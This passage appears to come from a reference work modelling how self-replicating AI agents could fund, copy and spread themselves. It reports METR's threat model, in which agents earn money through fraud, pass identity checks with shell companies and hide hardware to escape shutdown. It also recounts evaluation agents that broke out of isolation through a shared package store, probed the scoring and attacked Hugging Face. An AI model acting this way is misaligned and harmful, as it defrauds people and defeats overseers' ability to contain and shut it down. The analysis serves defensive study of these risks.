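An Azure cloud server with one A100 GPU, enough for a model with 27 billion parameters, costs $3.07 an hour, or about $2,241 a month, according to *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026). Suppose that rent is the only running cost and that a new copy starts with one month's rent:

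| Monthly income per copy | Monthly surplus | Doubling time, saving separately | Doubling time, pooled savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,241 | $0 | No growth | No growth |
| $2,465 | $224 | 10 months | 7 months |
| $3,362 | $1,121 | 2 months | 6 weeks |
| $4,482 | $2,241 | 1 month | 3 weeks |
| $8,964 | $6,723 | 10 days | 7 days |

Cheaper servers would let the population grow faster. Air and colleagues put the price of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour in May 2026. Giving each new copy a smaller reserve would speed growth even more. If a new copy started with one day's rent instead of a month's, a population earning twice its rent could double every day, but a single day without income could shut a new copy down.

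If hosting companies or the police remove a share m of the copies each month, the number of copies grows only while (y − c)/F is greater than m. Qu and colleagues state the same condition as a spawn rate above the takedown rate. At a removal rate of 10% a month, the copies in the table would need to earn $2,465 each to maintain their numbers.

Demand also limits the population. If customers spend a total of Y a month on the work that the copies can do, the carrying capacity is

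K = Y / c

A market worth $1 million a month could pay for about 446 of these servers. If each copy can earn up to twice its rent and the copies pool their savings, the population doubles every three weeks until 223 copies are doing all the available work. After that, each new copy reduces the others' income, and the gap between the population and the 446-server limit halves every three weeks.

### EternalSeedBox: a design tested on one workstation

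*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Matei Dogariu and Johan Pouwelse, September 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a program that buys servers for its own copies. Each copy runs on a rented server with 400 GB of storage, holds its own Bitcoin wallet and shares freely licensed videos over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Each server costs €98 for 30 days from SporeStack, a marketplace that accepts Bitcoin. A person has to set up the first server, but the program buys the rest by fixed rules.

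Every twelve hours, each copy checks its funds. If less than two days of its lease remain, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest live server in the fleet and lets the lease run out. If less than 30 days remain, it buys more time. It reproduces only if it would still have enough money afterwards, normally for 90 days. The new server gets a 30-day lease and 40% of the Bitcoin left in the parent's wallet. If the parent can pay for R days before reproducing, it can pay for

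R − 30 − 0.4(R − 60) = 0.6R − 6

days afterwards, which is at least 90 if R is at least 160. A parent at exactly 160 days gives up 70 days' rent, or about €229. The lease accounts for only €98 of this.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real program in a simulated economy. The servers were containers on one workstation, a stand-in replaced SporeStack, and the Bitcoin network was private. In the first run, the fleet received €10,000 at the start and earned nothing. It grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last server expired on day 153. At €3.27 per server per day, €10,000 pays for 3,061 server-days however many servers share it, so a single server that never reproduced could have run for more than eight years.

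In the second run, the simulator paid the servers about ten times their rent, partly because the test network lost roughly half of the payments. The fleet grew to about 70 servers by day 60, doubling about every ten days on average. It then fluctuated between roughly 40 and 80 until the workstation crashed on day 510, ending the run. The workstation could not reliably run many more servers, so the simulator stopped all payments when the fleet reached 60 and resumed them when it fell to 40. The fleet still grew to as many as 83, because servers with savings could keep reproducing after their income had stopped. The workstation's memory limited the run, so the result does not show how large a fleet real customers could support.

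Servers also inherited one trait that could vary, the amount of money they kept in reserve. While servers were earning income, those with small reserves reproduced about 50% faster than those with large ones. They also died slightly less often during the pauses, contrary to what Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured small reserves, but by day 450 the group with the largest reserves made up 43% of the live servers and the group with the smallest made up 40%. One run with short pauses is too little evidence to show which strategy is better.

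Neither run involved a paying customer. To pay for these servers, the fleet would have to charge about €241 a month per terabyte, roughly ten times the price of ordinary commercial storage. Dogariu and Pouwelse hope people will pay this for material that other services refuse to host. They leave the payment system to future work, and BitTorrent gives users no reason to pay once they have a file.

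The design also has weaknesses unrelated to rent. SporeStack is the only supplier, so it could stop all reproduction by refusing to sell. Every server also checks a public code repository once a minute and installs any update without verifying who wrote it, so anyone who controls the repository could shut down the whole fleet.

### METR's argument in 2024

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help, considered a more dangerous kind of self-funding program. It found no decisive barrier that would prevent AI agents outside human control from earning money, buying computing power and growing into a large population.

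METR's example of a source of income was business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to trick a company into sending them money. If rogue agents captured 5% of this market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could get GPUs by using shell companies to pass basic identity checks, or by buying gaming cards, which METR estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for inference. They could avoid a shutdown by spreading their hardware over many hidden sites.

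The 5% was an assumption rather than a measured ability, but it gives an idea of scale. Each $100 million a year would rent about 3,700 A100s at $3.07 an hour, or 11,400 at $1. That means thousands or tens of thousands of GPUs, and one GPU can serve several agents. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative version of the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, describes about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, 70% of them devoted to earning money. If each of the 100,000 needed its own A100 at $3.07 an hour, the rent would be $2.7 billion a year, well above METR's example.

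If agents support themselves by fraud, a limit on their income does little to prevent harm, because their income is other people's losses. Even a single copy does harm, since one with its own A100 has to steal at least $2,241 a month to stay online. By the time a population of such agents stops growing, its victims are losing at least enough to pay for every server it runs.

### What researchers have measured since

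Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench* (2025), tested many of the skills that METR assumes in its argument. Their 20 groups of tasks covered obtaining money and computing power, copying model weights, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. This standard is generous, because a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would meet it if the attempts were independent. Outside a test, self-copying software would also have to pay for its failed attempts.

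The models were good at buying computing power. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose a server of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* summary. They also had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching forged ID card. The institute expected newer image generators to make this check much easier to pass.

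The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that, on 11 of the 20 task groups, the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. However, the tests used simplified tasks and, where possible, simulated services. The results are evidence that a model with money could rent a server, but not that it could earn enough to pay the rent every month.

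In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched Spore.fun, an experiment in which language model agents each issued a cryptocurrency token on a real market and used the proceeds to pay for computing. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the experiment for several months. An agent could reproduce once its token reached a market value of $500,000, and was supposed to destroy itself if it missed this target by a deadline, for example 14 days.

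The founding agent had two descendants in the second generation, then six, four and one in the next three. On 18 May 2025 only the founder was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet, enough to rent the A100 server in the earlier example for more than four years. The founder could evidently support itself, but the population could not keep growing. Income depended on speculators' enthusiasm, and automated traders bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared, leaving little money for the newly created agents. Even this small population had human help, since the developers had to change the launch procedure to protect later generations.

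There is little evidence about how much agents can earn from ordinary paid work. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which an agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. They also cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, slightly more than the roughly $1 an hour that one AI company said its model cost to run, but much less than the price of the Azure server. One good week is weak evidence of a steady income, and models have improved greatly since these results.

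Agents inside an AI company may not need an income, because the company already pays for the computing they use. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small deployment without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

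### Competition for GPUs and paid work

One objection to METR's argument is that governments and suppliers could shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply. Fraud is hard to stop, but renting many GPUs leaves records with companies that can refuse further orders. More agents are also easier to detect. If the removal rate rises with the population, growth stops when that rate reaches (y − c)/F, which is a copy's income minus its rent, divided by its set-up cost, even if the agents could find more customers. If a copy earns twice its rent and costs a month's rent to set up, growth stops when copies last a month on average.

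Defenders of the argument reply that many GPUs are already in private hands and that some companies rent them out with almost no identity checks. Agents could pay people to buy more, or move to countries with looser rules. If the agents worked in dozens of separate groups, finding one group would not expose the rest. Some defenders concede that the agents would probably get only a small share of the world's GPUs, and that their access would worsen as suppliers handled new chips more carefully. Controls could therefore make K much smaller without reducing it to zero.

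Rogue agents would also have to compete for paid work. They can charge less than people, but so can a company that runs the same model legally and doesn't have to hide. Companies with stronger models can win the better-paid jobs and outbid the agents for GPUs. As prices fall towards the costs of the most efficient competitor, agents running a weaker model stop earning more than they spend. Similarly, a botnet that can survive on fewer free devices can exclude another botnet.

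A commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* says that an agent built only to copy itself does not need to beat its rivals, so long as it can pay for itself. Breaking even keeps an existing copy running, but without a surplus the agent cannot pay for new copies, so each takedown shrinks the population. Qu and colleagues argue more convincingly that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field or for part of the time.

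Crime is an obvious candidate for such a field because legitimate companies stay out of it, but criminals also use AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals adopt these tools, reports signs of saturation, with much lower profit per unit pushing criminals to operate at an even larger scale. It also reports almost no discussion of using AI to expand most established kinds of cybercrime, such as ransomware. A newcomer might therefore earn much less per victim than past crime figures suggest, though falling profits would also give it a reason to target more people.

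### Agents that copy only text files

An agent can avoid most of the set-up cost by not copying the model. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents like those built with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and lets it work for long periods. Each agent is distinguished by about 50 KB of text files containing its personality and instructions. To reproduce, it rents a server, installs OpenClaw, copies the files and starts the new agent, which sends its inference requests to a company that runs the model. RepliBench had already considered this kind of replication.

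The files are about a million times smaller than the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model, and a typical home connection can send them in about 0.02 seconds. Some hosting companies offer small servers for free. With F close to zero, a copy barely has to save before it reproduces, so a successful population could fill its market very quickly. Its size would then depend on how much inference the copies could afford.

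Buying inference can also be cheaper than running a model. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* found that, at the prices it considered, token costs alone did not justify keeping a single A100 server running all month. An agent that buys inference pays by the token, so it avoids paying for a GPU when it has no work.

An agent can also easily edit the text files that hold its instructions before passing them on, and versions that earn more or attract less attention will leave more copies. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists scams, phishing, spam and the use of other people's computing resources as the most foreseeable harms. It compares the threat to computer viruses and describes it as less severe than models copying their own weights, but likely to arrive sooner.

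Relying on an outside model makes these agents easier to stop. In a comment on *Personality Self-Replicators*, the author expects early cases to use one of the leading commercial models. As with the closed models on the Kubernetes cluster, the provider could then stop every copy at once if it recognised the agents' requests. Hosting companies could also close the servers, and payment companies could block the agents' money.

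The agents could respond by switching to another provider or disguising their requests. But another provider would be safe only if it failed to recognise them or didn't care. They could escape this dependence by running an open model themselves, but they would then need a GPU, which would again cost $2,241 a month at Azure's price.

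## Collaborating AI agents: a minimum population as well as a maximum

Most of the replicators described so far can start again from a single copy, because each copy reproduces by itself. One exception, in Tierra, was a 61-instruction program that could reproduce only next to others like itself. Similarly, if AI agents needed each other's help to break into new machines, a large group might grow where a small one would die out. The population would then have a minimum viable size as well as a maximum, and a low enough resource limit could prevent growth altogether.

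### The Allee effect

Ecologists call this the Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish on its own. In the logistic equation, each individual reproduces fastest when the population is tiny. With an Allee effect, the growth rate per individual rises with numbers, at least while the population is small. The effect is weak if small populations still grow, only more slowly, and strong if populations below a critical size shrink and die out.

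Yeast growing on table sugar has a strong Allee effect. The cells break the sugar down outside their membranes, and about 99% of the digestible product drifts away to other cells. According to *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, a repeatedly diluted culture survives only if it starts with enough cells. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes how a very dense culture also shrinks because the cells compete for too little food.

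Honey bee colonies probably have a minimum size too. A queen cannot found a hive without enough workers, and the packages that beekeepers buy to start one average around 11,000 bees. *How Hives Collapse* (Dennis and Kemp, 2016) models a hive in which more adult bees mean better care of the young and fewer deaths. The model has a lower critical size, below which the hive collapses, and an upper stable size. Higher mortality raises the critical size and reduces the stable size until they meet, after which a hive of any size collapses.

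### A growth equation for collaborating agents

In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, applied the same idea to AI agents that take over computing resources and use them to run more agents. They count only working agents that can help to add others, so a stolen server with a broken copy on it does not count. Their equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

where

- N is the number of agents
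- τ (tau) is the average time that one attempt to add agents takes
- p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt by all N agents succeeds
- κ (kappa) is the average number of new agents per existing agent when an attempt succeeds
- μ (mu) is the share of existing agents lost during one attempt, for example because someone shuts them down or their money runs out.

The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. If a success doubles the population (κ = 1) and a fifth of the agents disappear during each attempt (μ = 0.2), the agents must succeed more than 20% of the time for the population to grow.

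If each agent works alone, its probability of success does not depend on N. A population of any size then grows if that probability is above μ/κ and shrinks if it is below. The success rates of 6% to 33% that Palisade measured for models copying themselves are for agents working alone. When agents collaborate, whether the population grows also depends on its size, because a larger group may succeed where a smaller one with the same model fails.

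### How success rises with numbers

Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They make three assumptions:

1. Searching one level deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. The probability of failure therefore falls exponentially with depth.
2. Each extra level multiplies the work by a constant factor, so depth rises only with the logarithm of the work.
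3. N agents do N times as much useful work as one, because they explore different branches and share what they find.

Together these give

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the observed success rate of a group of N_ref agents, and β (beta) measures how much the agents gain from collaborating. Each doubling of the population multiplies the probability of failure by 2^(−β).

In their main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. With p_crit = 0.20, a population of 16 shrinks, and the laboratory might conclude that the model is safe. But with β = 0.035, the success rate rises to 14% for 64 agents, 18% for 256 and 22% for 1,024. It passes 20% at

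N_crit = 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463 agents

A population above this size grows, although no agent in it is more capable than the 16 in the test. The success rate rises slowly, since each doubling of the population removes only 2.4% of the remaining failures, and reaching 50% would take more than 300 million agents. Growth is also slow just above the threshold. If κ is 1, a population of 1,024 needs about 23 attempts to double, while one of 10,000 needs about eight.

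The threshold of 463 describes the average over many possible runs, and a single run could go either way. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, a group of 300 has a 19% chance of success on its next attempt, which would take it to 540. A group of 500 that fails shrinks to 400. At a success rate of 20%, a typical run has one success for every four failures, which leaves

1.8 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 74%

of the original agents. The average stays level only because a few lucky runs grow enormously. For a typical run to grow, the success rate would have to be above about 27.5%, which takes some 7,800 agents. The gap is smaller if each attempt adds and loses fewer agents.

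### Adding a limit on resources

Crawley and Tanaka assume that κ is constant, which means computers, stolen credentials and other resources never become scarce. Above the threshold, the population in their model therefore grows without end. They suggest making κ depend on N if resources run short, but do not choose a formula or calculate the effect. The formula and results in the rest of this subsection, and later calculations based on them, are this reference's own extension.

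The simplest choice is the brake from the logistic equation:

κ(N) = κ(1 − N/K)

In this formula, K is the number of agents that the available resources could support if none were ever lost. Losses keep the actual population below it. The population now grows only if

(1 − N/K) × p(N) > p_crit

or, solving for K,

K > N × p(N) / (p(N) − p_crit)

With Crawley and Tanaka's numbers, a population of 500 could grow only if K were above about 47,000. Its success rate is 20.2%, so it can hardly afford any scarcity at all. A population of 3,000 succeeds 25.1% of the time, but uses up more of the resources itself, and needs a K of about 14,800. The requirement is lowest at about 1,114 agents, where p(N) is 22.4%. Such a population can grow while it uses less than 10.8% of the resources, so K must be at least

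1,114 / 0.108 ≈ 10,300

If K is below this figure, no population can grow, whatever its size. Even a limit 22 times the threshold of 463 can prevent growth.

| K | Smallest population that grows | Size at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | None |
| 12,000 | 750 | 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 570 | 4,800 |
| 100,000 | 480 | 36,100 |
| No limit | 463 | Never |

As in Dennis and Kemp's hive model, the minimum and maximum population sizes move closer together as conditions worsen, and then both disappear. Even when the population can grow, it stops well below K. With room for 20,000 agents, it settles below 5,000.

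K must be counted in agents, because one machine may run several. The earlier calculation for Palisade's models assumed that 10,000 suitable servers were within reach. With one agent per server, K would be 10,000 and this population could not grow. If each server could run three agents at once, just as the 80 GB GPUs in the Toronto study could handle three requests, K would be 30,000 and a large enough population could grow.

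### Shared bottlenecks

This extension treats a shortage as a lack of room for new agents, but a shortage can also make existing agents less effective. In an appendix, Crawley and Tanaka consider a group whose useful work levels off because everything has to pass through one communication channel or coordinator. A fixed pool of GPUs shared by all the agents, as in the Toronto worm's main runs, would have a similar effect.

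If the work levels off at a scale of about 1,500 agents, the threshold in the example rises from 463 to 550. More importantly, β now has a minimum of about 0.026, below which no number of agents can reach a 20% success rate and every population shrinks.

In another version, agents get in each other's way so much that adding more eventually reduces the total work. If total work peaks at 1,500 agents, a population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents. This sets a maximum even if computers are unlimited. But Crawley and Tanaka point out that this maximum applies only if the agents cannot avoid the congestion. If they can leave some agents idle or split into independent groups, the total work levels off instead of falling.

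### More capable agents need less room

A limit that prevents growth for one generation of models may fail for the next. The table keeps p_crit at 0.20 and changes the success rate of 16 agents, the gain from collaboration, or both:

| Success rate of 16 agents, p_ref | Collaboration gain, β | Threshold with no resource limit | K below which no population grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.035 | 463 | 10,300 |
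| 15% | 0.035 | 90 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 86 | 1,070 |
| 15% | 0.07 | 38 | 470 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 16 | 360 |

A resource limit of 5,000 agents would prevent growth only in the first row. An improvement from 10% to 15% might look minor in a test report, but it reduces the required limit by a factor of five. Once 16 agents succeed more than 20% of the time, a group of that size can grow without extra help if resources are plentiful.

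Shutting agents down faster raises the threshold. If the share lost per attempt rises by a tenth, from 20% to 22% with κ = 1, the threshold in the original example roughly doubles to 950, and the K needed for growth rises from 10,300 to about 23,700. If losses instead double from 20% to 40%, the threshold is about 1.7 million agents. The threshold for a real population is hard to predict because a small error in the estimated losses changes it greatly.

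### What researchers have measured

Nobody has measured p(N) for agents trying to add more agents, and the values of p_ref, κ and μ in the example are illustrative. Researchers have some evidence about how much collaboration helps on other tasks.

Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write a working attack on a known software flaw, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents used. On a test of difficult web searches, it was between 0.113 and 0.328. Each fit uses data from three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka note that many other curves would fit equally well and predict very different results for large groups.

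Even within the range of β for SEC-Bench Pro, the threshold and the minimum K vary widely. With the example's other numbers, a β of 0.025 gives a threshold of about 1,780 agents and prevents growth if K is below about 53,500. With a β of 0.069, the threshold falls to about 88 agents and the minimum K to about 1,110.

A test with much larger groups supports gains of a similar size. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild large programs from scratch within six hours. On pandoc, a document converter, one agent's program passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. If the share of failed tests stands in for the probability of failure, β is about 0.06 up to 128 agents and 0.04 from there to 1,024. Adding agents beyond 128 still helped, but β fell, whereas the model assumes it is constant. The average over five programs, tested only up to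 128 agents, gives a β of about 0.026.

Other experiments found that adding agents can worsen performance. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave groups and single agents the same total amount of computation. The groups' results ranged from 81% better than a single agent's on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. A group has to use some of its computation on messages, and its members can build on each other's mistakes. For tasks in which a user supplies information bit by bit, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent was the better choice at every level of capability it compared under the same conditions.

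Only part of the work of copying a model to a new server can be done in parallel. Agents can divide up the search for vulnerable machines, but they have to break into a machine, install the model and start it in that order. The comparison by Kim and colleagues is most relevant to agents that share a fixed supply of inference. If each new agent brings its own GPU, the total computation grows with the population, as it did in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues.

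The assumption about κ is at least as important as the one about p(N), and has less evidence to support it. In the model, one success gives every agent room for κ more, so a group of 10,000 gains room for a hundred times as many new agents as a group of 100. This could happen if the agents found a flaw that opened many machines at once. But a typical break-in opens a fixed number of machines, however many agents worked on it. If each success made room for 100 agents and a fifth of the population disappeared per attempt, the population could not stay above 500 even if every attempt succeeded.

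Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for experiments rather than a forecast. They propose that laboratories gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments and measure how success changes. They note a large gap in existing tests, since OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents.

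### 1,200 agents on one message board

Much larger groups of agents have already collaborated on real attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, intending to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about how the evaluation scored them.

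The agents shared tools and discoveries, handed out tasks and reserved work, much as the model's third assumption requires. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances but would tell the others something useful. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even over a long run. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated, and METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted them. The incident is good evidence that hundreds of agents can work together, but it does not provide a value for β.

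The group grew from one member to about 1,200, but this is not evidence of reproduction, because the agents came from OpenAI's own evaluation runs. More joined the message board when new batches started, and activity fell after many runs ended early on 12 July. Crawley and Tanaka also count the recruitment of agents that are already running as population growth, and the group did grow in that sense. But recruitment alone cannot make a group larger than the number of agents that someone else has started.

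### Keeping a population below its minimum

A minimum size gives defenders an advantage they lack against a worm or a fork bomb, which can regrow from a single copy. If K is 20,000 in the example, the population settles at about 4,800 agents. Removing 90% of them at once would leave 480, fewer than the 570 needed for growth, and the population would on average shrink even if the defenders did nothing more. Removing 80% would leave 960, and the population would recover.

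Defenders could also stop the growth by cutting the agents' communications. A connected population of 1,600 is well above the threshold of 463, but splitting it into eight groups of 200 that cannot share discoveries would put every group below the threshold. This would work only while the groups stayed separate. OpenAI's agents found a channel nobody had intended to give them, and a group that reconnects regains its former success rate at once.

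Neither measure prevents harm that a small population can do. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to copy themselves, so whether their population could grow made no difference to that attack.

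## How many copies the world's chips and electricity could support

In the example of collaborating agents, a population could grow only if there was room for at least about 10,000 of them. The memory of the world's data-centre AI chips in late 2026 could hold far more than that, roughly 200 million copies of a small language model or 8 million copies of a very large one. Those figures are the carrying capacity, K, for a replicator that had taken over all of these chips. A real one would reach only a fraction of them.

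### The world's stock of AI chips

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so the research group Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing power then grew about 2.6-fold in a year. Growth at that rate from the September 2025 figure gives about 42 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. Chips take roughly one or two quarters to install, so most of these were probably running by December.

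Another calculation gives a similar total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, which may be too high because some of the sites were still under construction.

40 million is therefore a reasonable round figure. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and applying the same margin here gives a range of 27 to 60 million.

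### Dividing the memory by the size of a copy

H100-equivalents measure speed, but a copy of a language model first of all needs memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the number of racks that Nvidia had sold of its two main recent systems, and the memory in each:

27,000 × 13.4 TB + 21,000 × 20.7 TB ≈ 800,000 TB

These racks made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 8 million H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent came with about 100 GB of memory. Older chips have similar amounts. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 GB for the H100 and 141 GB for its successor, the H200. At 100 GB each, 40 million H100-equivalents have 4 billion GB.

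A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 20 GB at 4 bits per parameter, including some working memory, and about 60 GB at 16 bits. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, needs 500 GB at 4 bits.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 27 million | 40 million | 60 million |
| Memory per H100-equivalent | 80 GB | 100 GB | 120 GB |
| Total memory | 2.2 billion GB | 4 billion GB | 7.2 billion GB |
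| Memory per small copy | 60 GB | 20 GB | 20 GB |
| **K for the small model** | **36 million** | **200 million** | **360 million** |
| Memory per large copy | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 500 GB |
| **K for the large model** | **2.2 million** | **8 million** | **14 million** |

The low and high columns assume that all the errors push the result in the same direction, so the true figure is probably closer to the middle of the range. For the small model, the largest uncertainty is how much the replicator compresses its weights.

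The large model's K is also less reliable, because each copy needs seven H100s or three of Nvidia's newer B200s, with fast connections between them. Chips in small or badly connected groups can't run it, while the small model fits on a single chip.

### More agents than copies

Agents can share a copy, so K does not limit their number. Epoch AI calculated that the racks above, running Kimi K2.6 and giving every user at least 35 tokens per second, could produce 20 billion tokens per second for short requests and 500 million for very long ones. At 35 tokens per second each, that is enough for about 570 million agents writing at once with short requests, or 14 million with very long ones.

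The same racks could hold only 1.6 million copies of the weights, even if they stored nothing else. A replicator would do better to load one copy per rack and use the rest of the memory for its agents' text. Breaking into computers usually produces long histories of commands and output, so the lower figure is the better guide. The racks were only about a fifth of the stock that existed in late 2026.

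### How much of the stock a replicator could reach

Nearly all of these chips belong to someone who wants to use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from such companies, and a copy could get onto rented chips through a customer's account.

A replicator couldn't run on the 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that were waiting to be installed at the end of 2025. Chips that are installed but idle would be ideal, but they are probably becoming rarer. Epoch AI puts demand for generated text at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows about 3.4-fold. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A replicator that rents chips would have to outbid other customers, and one that steals them would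 often be taking them from work that someone is waiting for.

Consumer devices add little memory. If each of the 1.3 million Android TV boxes in the botnet that Japanese police helped to disrupt had 3 GB free, they would offer about 4 million GB, or 0.1% of the memory on data-centre AI chips. Gaming cards matter more. METR's 2024 estimate put their share of inference computing power at a tenth, but the share has probably fallen since then because data centres have grown so quickly. Owners rarely monitor their home devices, which makes the devices attractive targets for a replicator.

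The table gives K for three shares of the stock, and the number of doublings needed to reach it from a single copy. The last column gives the power the chips and their cooling would draw at full load, at 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| Share of the stock | H100-equivalents | Small copies | Doublings | Large copies | Doublings | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 200,000 | 17.6 | 8,000 | 13.0 | 60 MW |
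| 1% | 400,000 | 2 million | 20.9 | 80,000 | 16.3 | 600 MW |
| 5% | 2 million | 10 million | 23.3 | 400,000 | 18.6 | 3 GW |
| All of it | 40 million | 200 million | 27.6 | 8 million | 22.9 | 60 GW |

A replicator that stole 5% of the world's chips would have more than the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If it could not get at chips belonging to the five big owners, it would need about a sixth of everyone else's to reach 5%. A 1% share is about what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. For comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent a data centre with 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another.

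A share of 0.1% is easier to imagine, since it is about one in every 290 H100-equivalents outside the five big owners, and it would still hold 200,000 small copies. Growing from 0.1% to 5% takes fewer than six doublings. The small model's success rate in Palisade's test implies a doubling time of 2.4 hours, so this growth would take about 14 hours if the copies could find and break into servers that quickly.

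### Power per copy

Newer data-centre chips draw far more power than their predecessors. Epoch AI lists maximum ratings of 400 watts for an A100, 700 for an H100 and 1,200 for a B200. But the B200 does about 2.5 times as much computing as the H100, so it uses about a third less energy for the same work.

Less than half of an AI data centre's electricity goes to the chips, as Ostrovsky explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Much of the rest goes to cooling. Liquid flowing through metal plates absorbs heat from the servers and transfers it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

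Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment. That is close to the peak demand of New York State, and comes to 1.5 kilowatts for each of the 20 million H100-equivalents. A small copy that takes up a fifth of an H100-equivalent's memory accounts for 300 watts, and a large copy for 7.5 kilowatts. These figures may be somewhat high, because the estimate assumes that a data centre draws 2.5 times as much power as its chips. Elsewhere Epoch AI says it draws roughly twice as much, which would give 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

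Worldwide, chips would run out long before electricity. The world consumed 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That averages about 3,300 GW, which could power around 11 billion small copies or 435 million large ones, over 50 times as many as the chips could hold.

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, as Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports from IEA figures. That is an average of 55 GW, much of it used by ordinary servers. All of that power could run about 185 million small copies or 7.4 million large ones. These limits are nearly the same as those set by memory because companies don't usually buy chips they can't power.

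### Local limits on power

Electricity is a much tighter limit at any one site. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks that delay data centres, along with memory and advanced chip packaging. Some companies generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The AI company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. That site could run about 19,000 large copies at 7.5 kilowatts each.

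The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 GW, enough for roughly 930,000 large copies. A company that wants a bigger data centre has to combine several sources of power or link several sites. A replicator made of separate copies doesn't have to do either, because its copies can run wherever there are chips.

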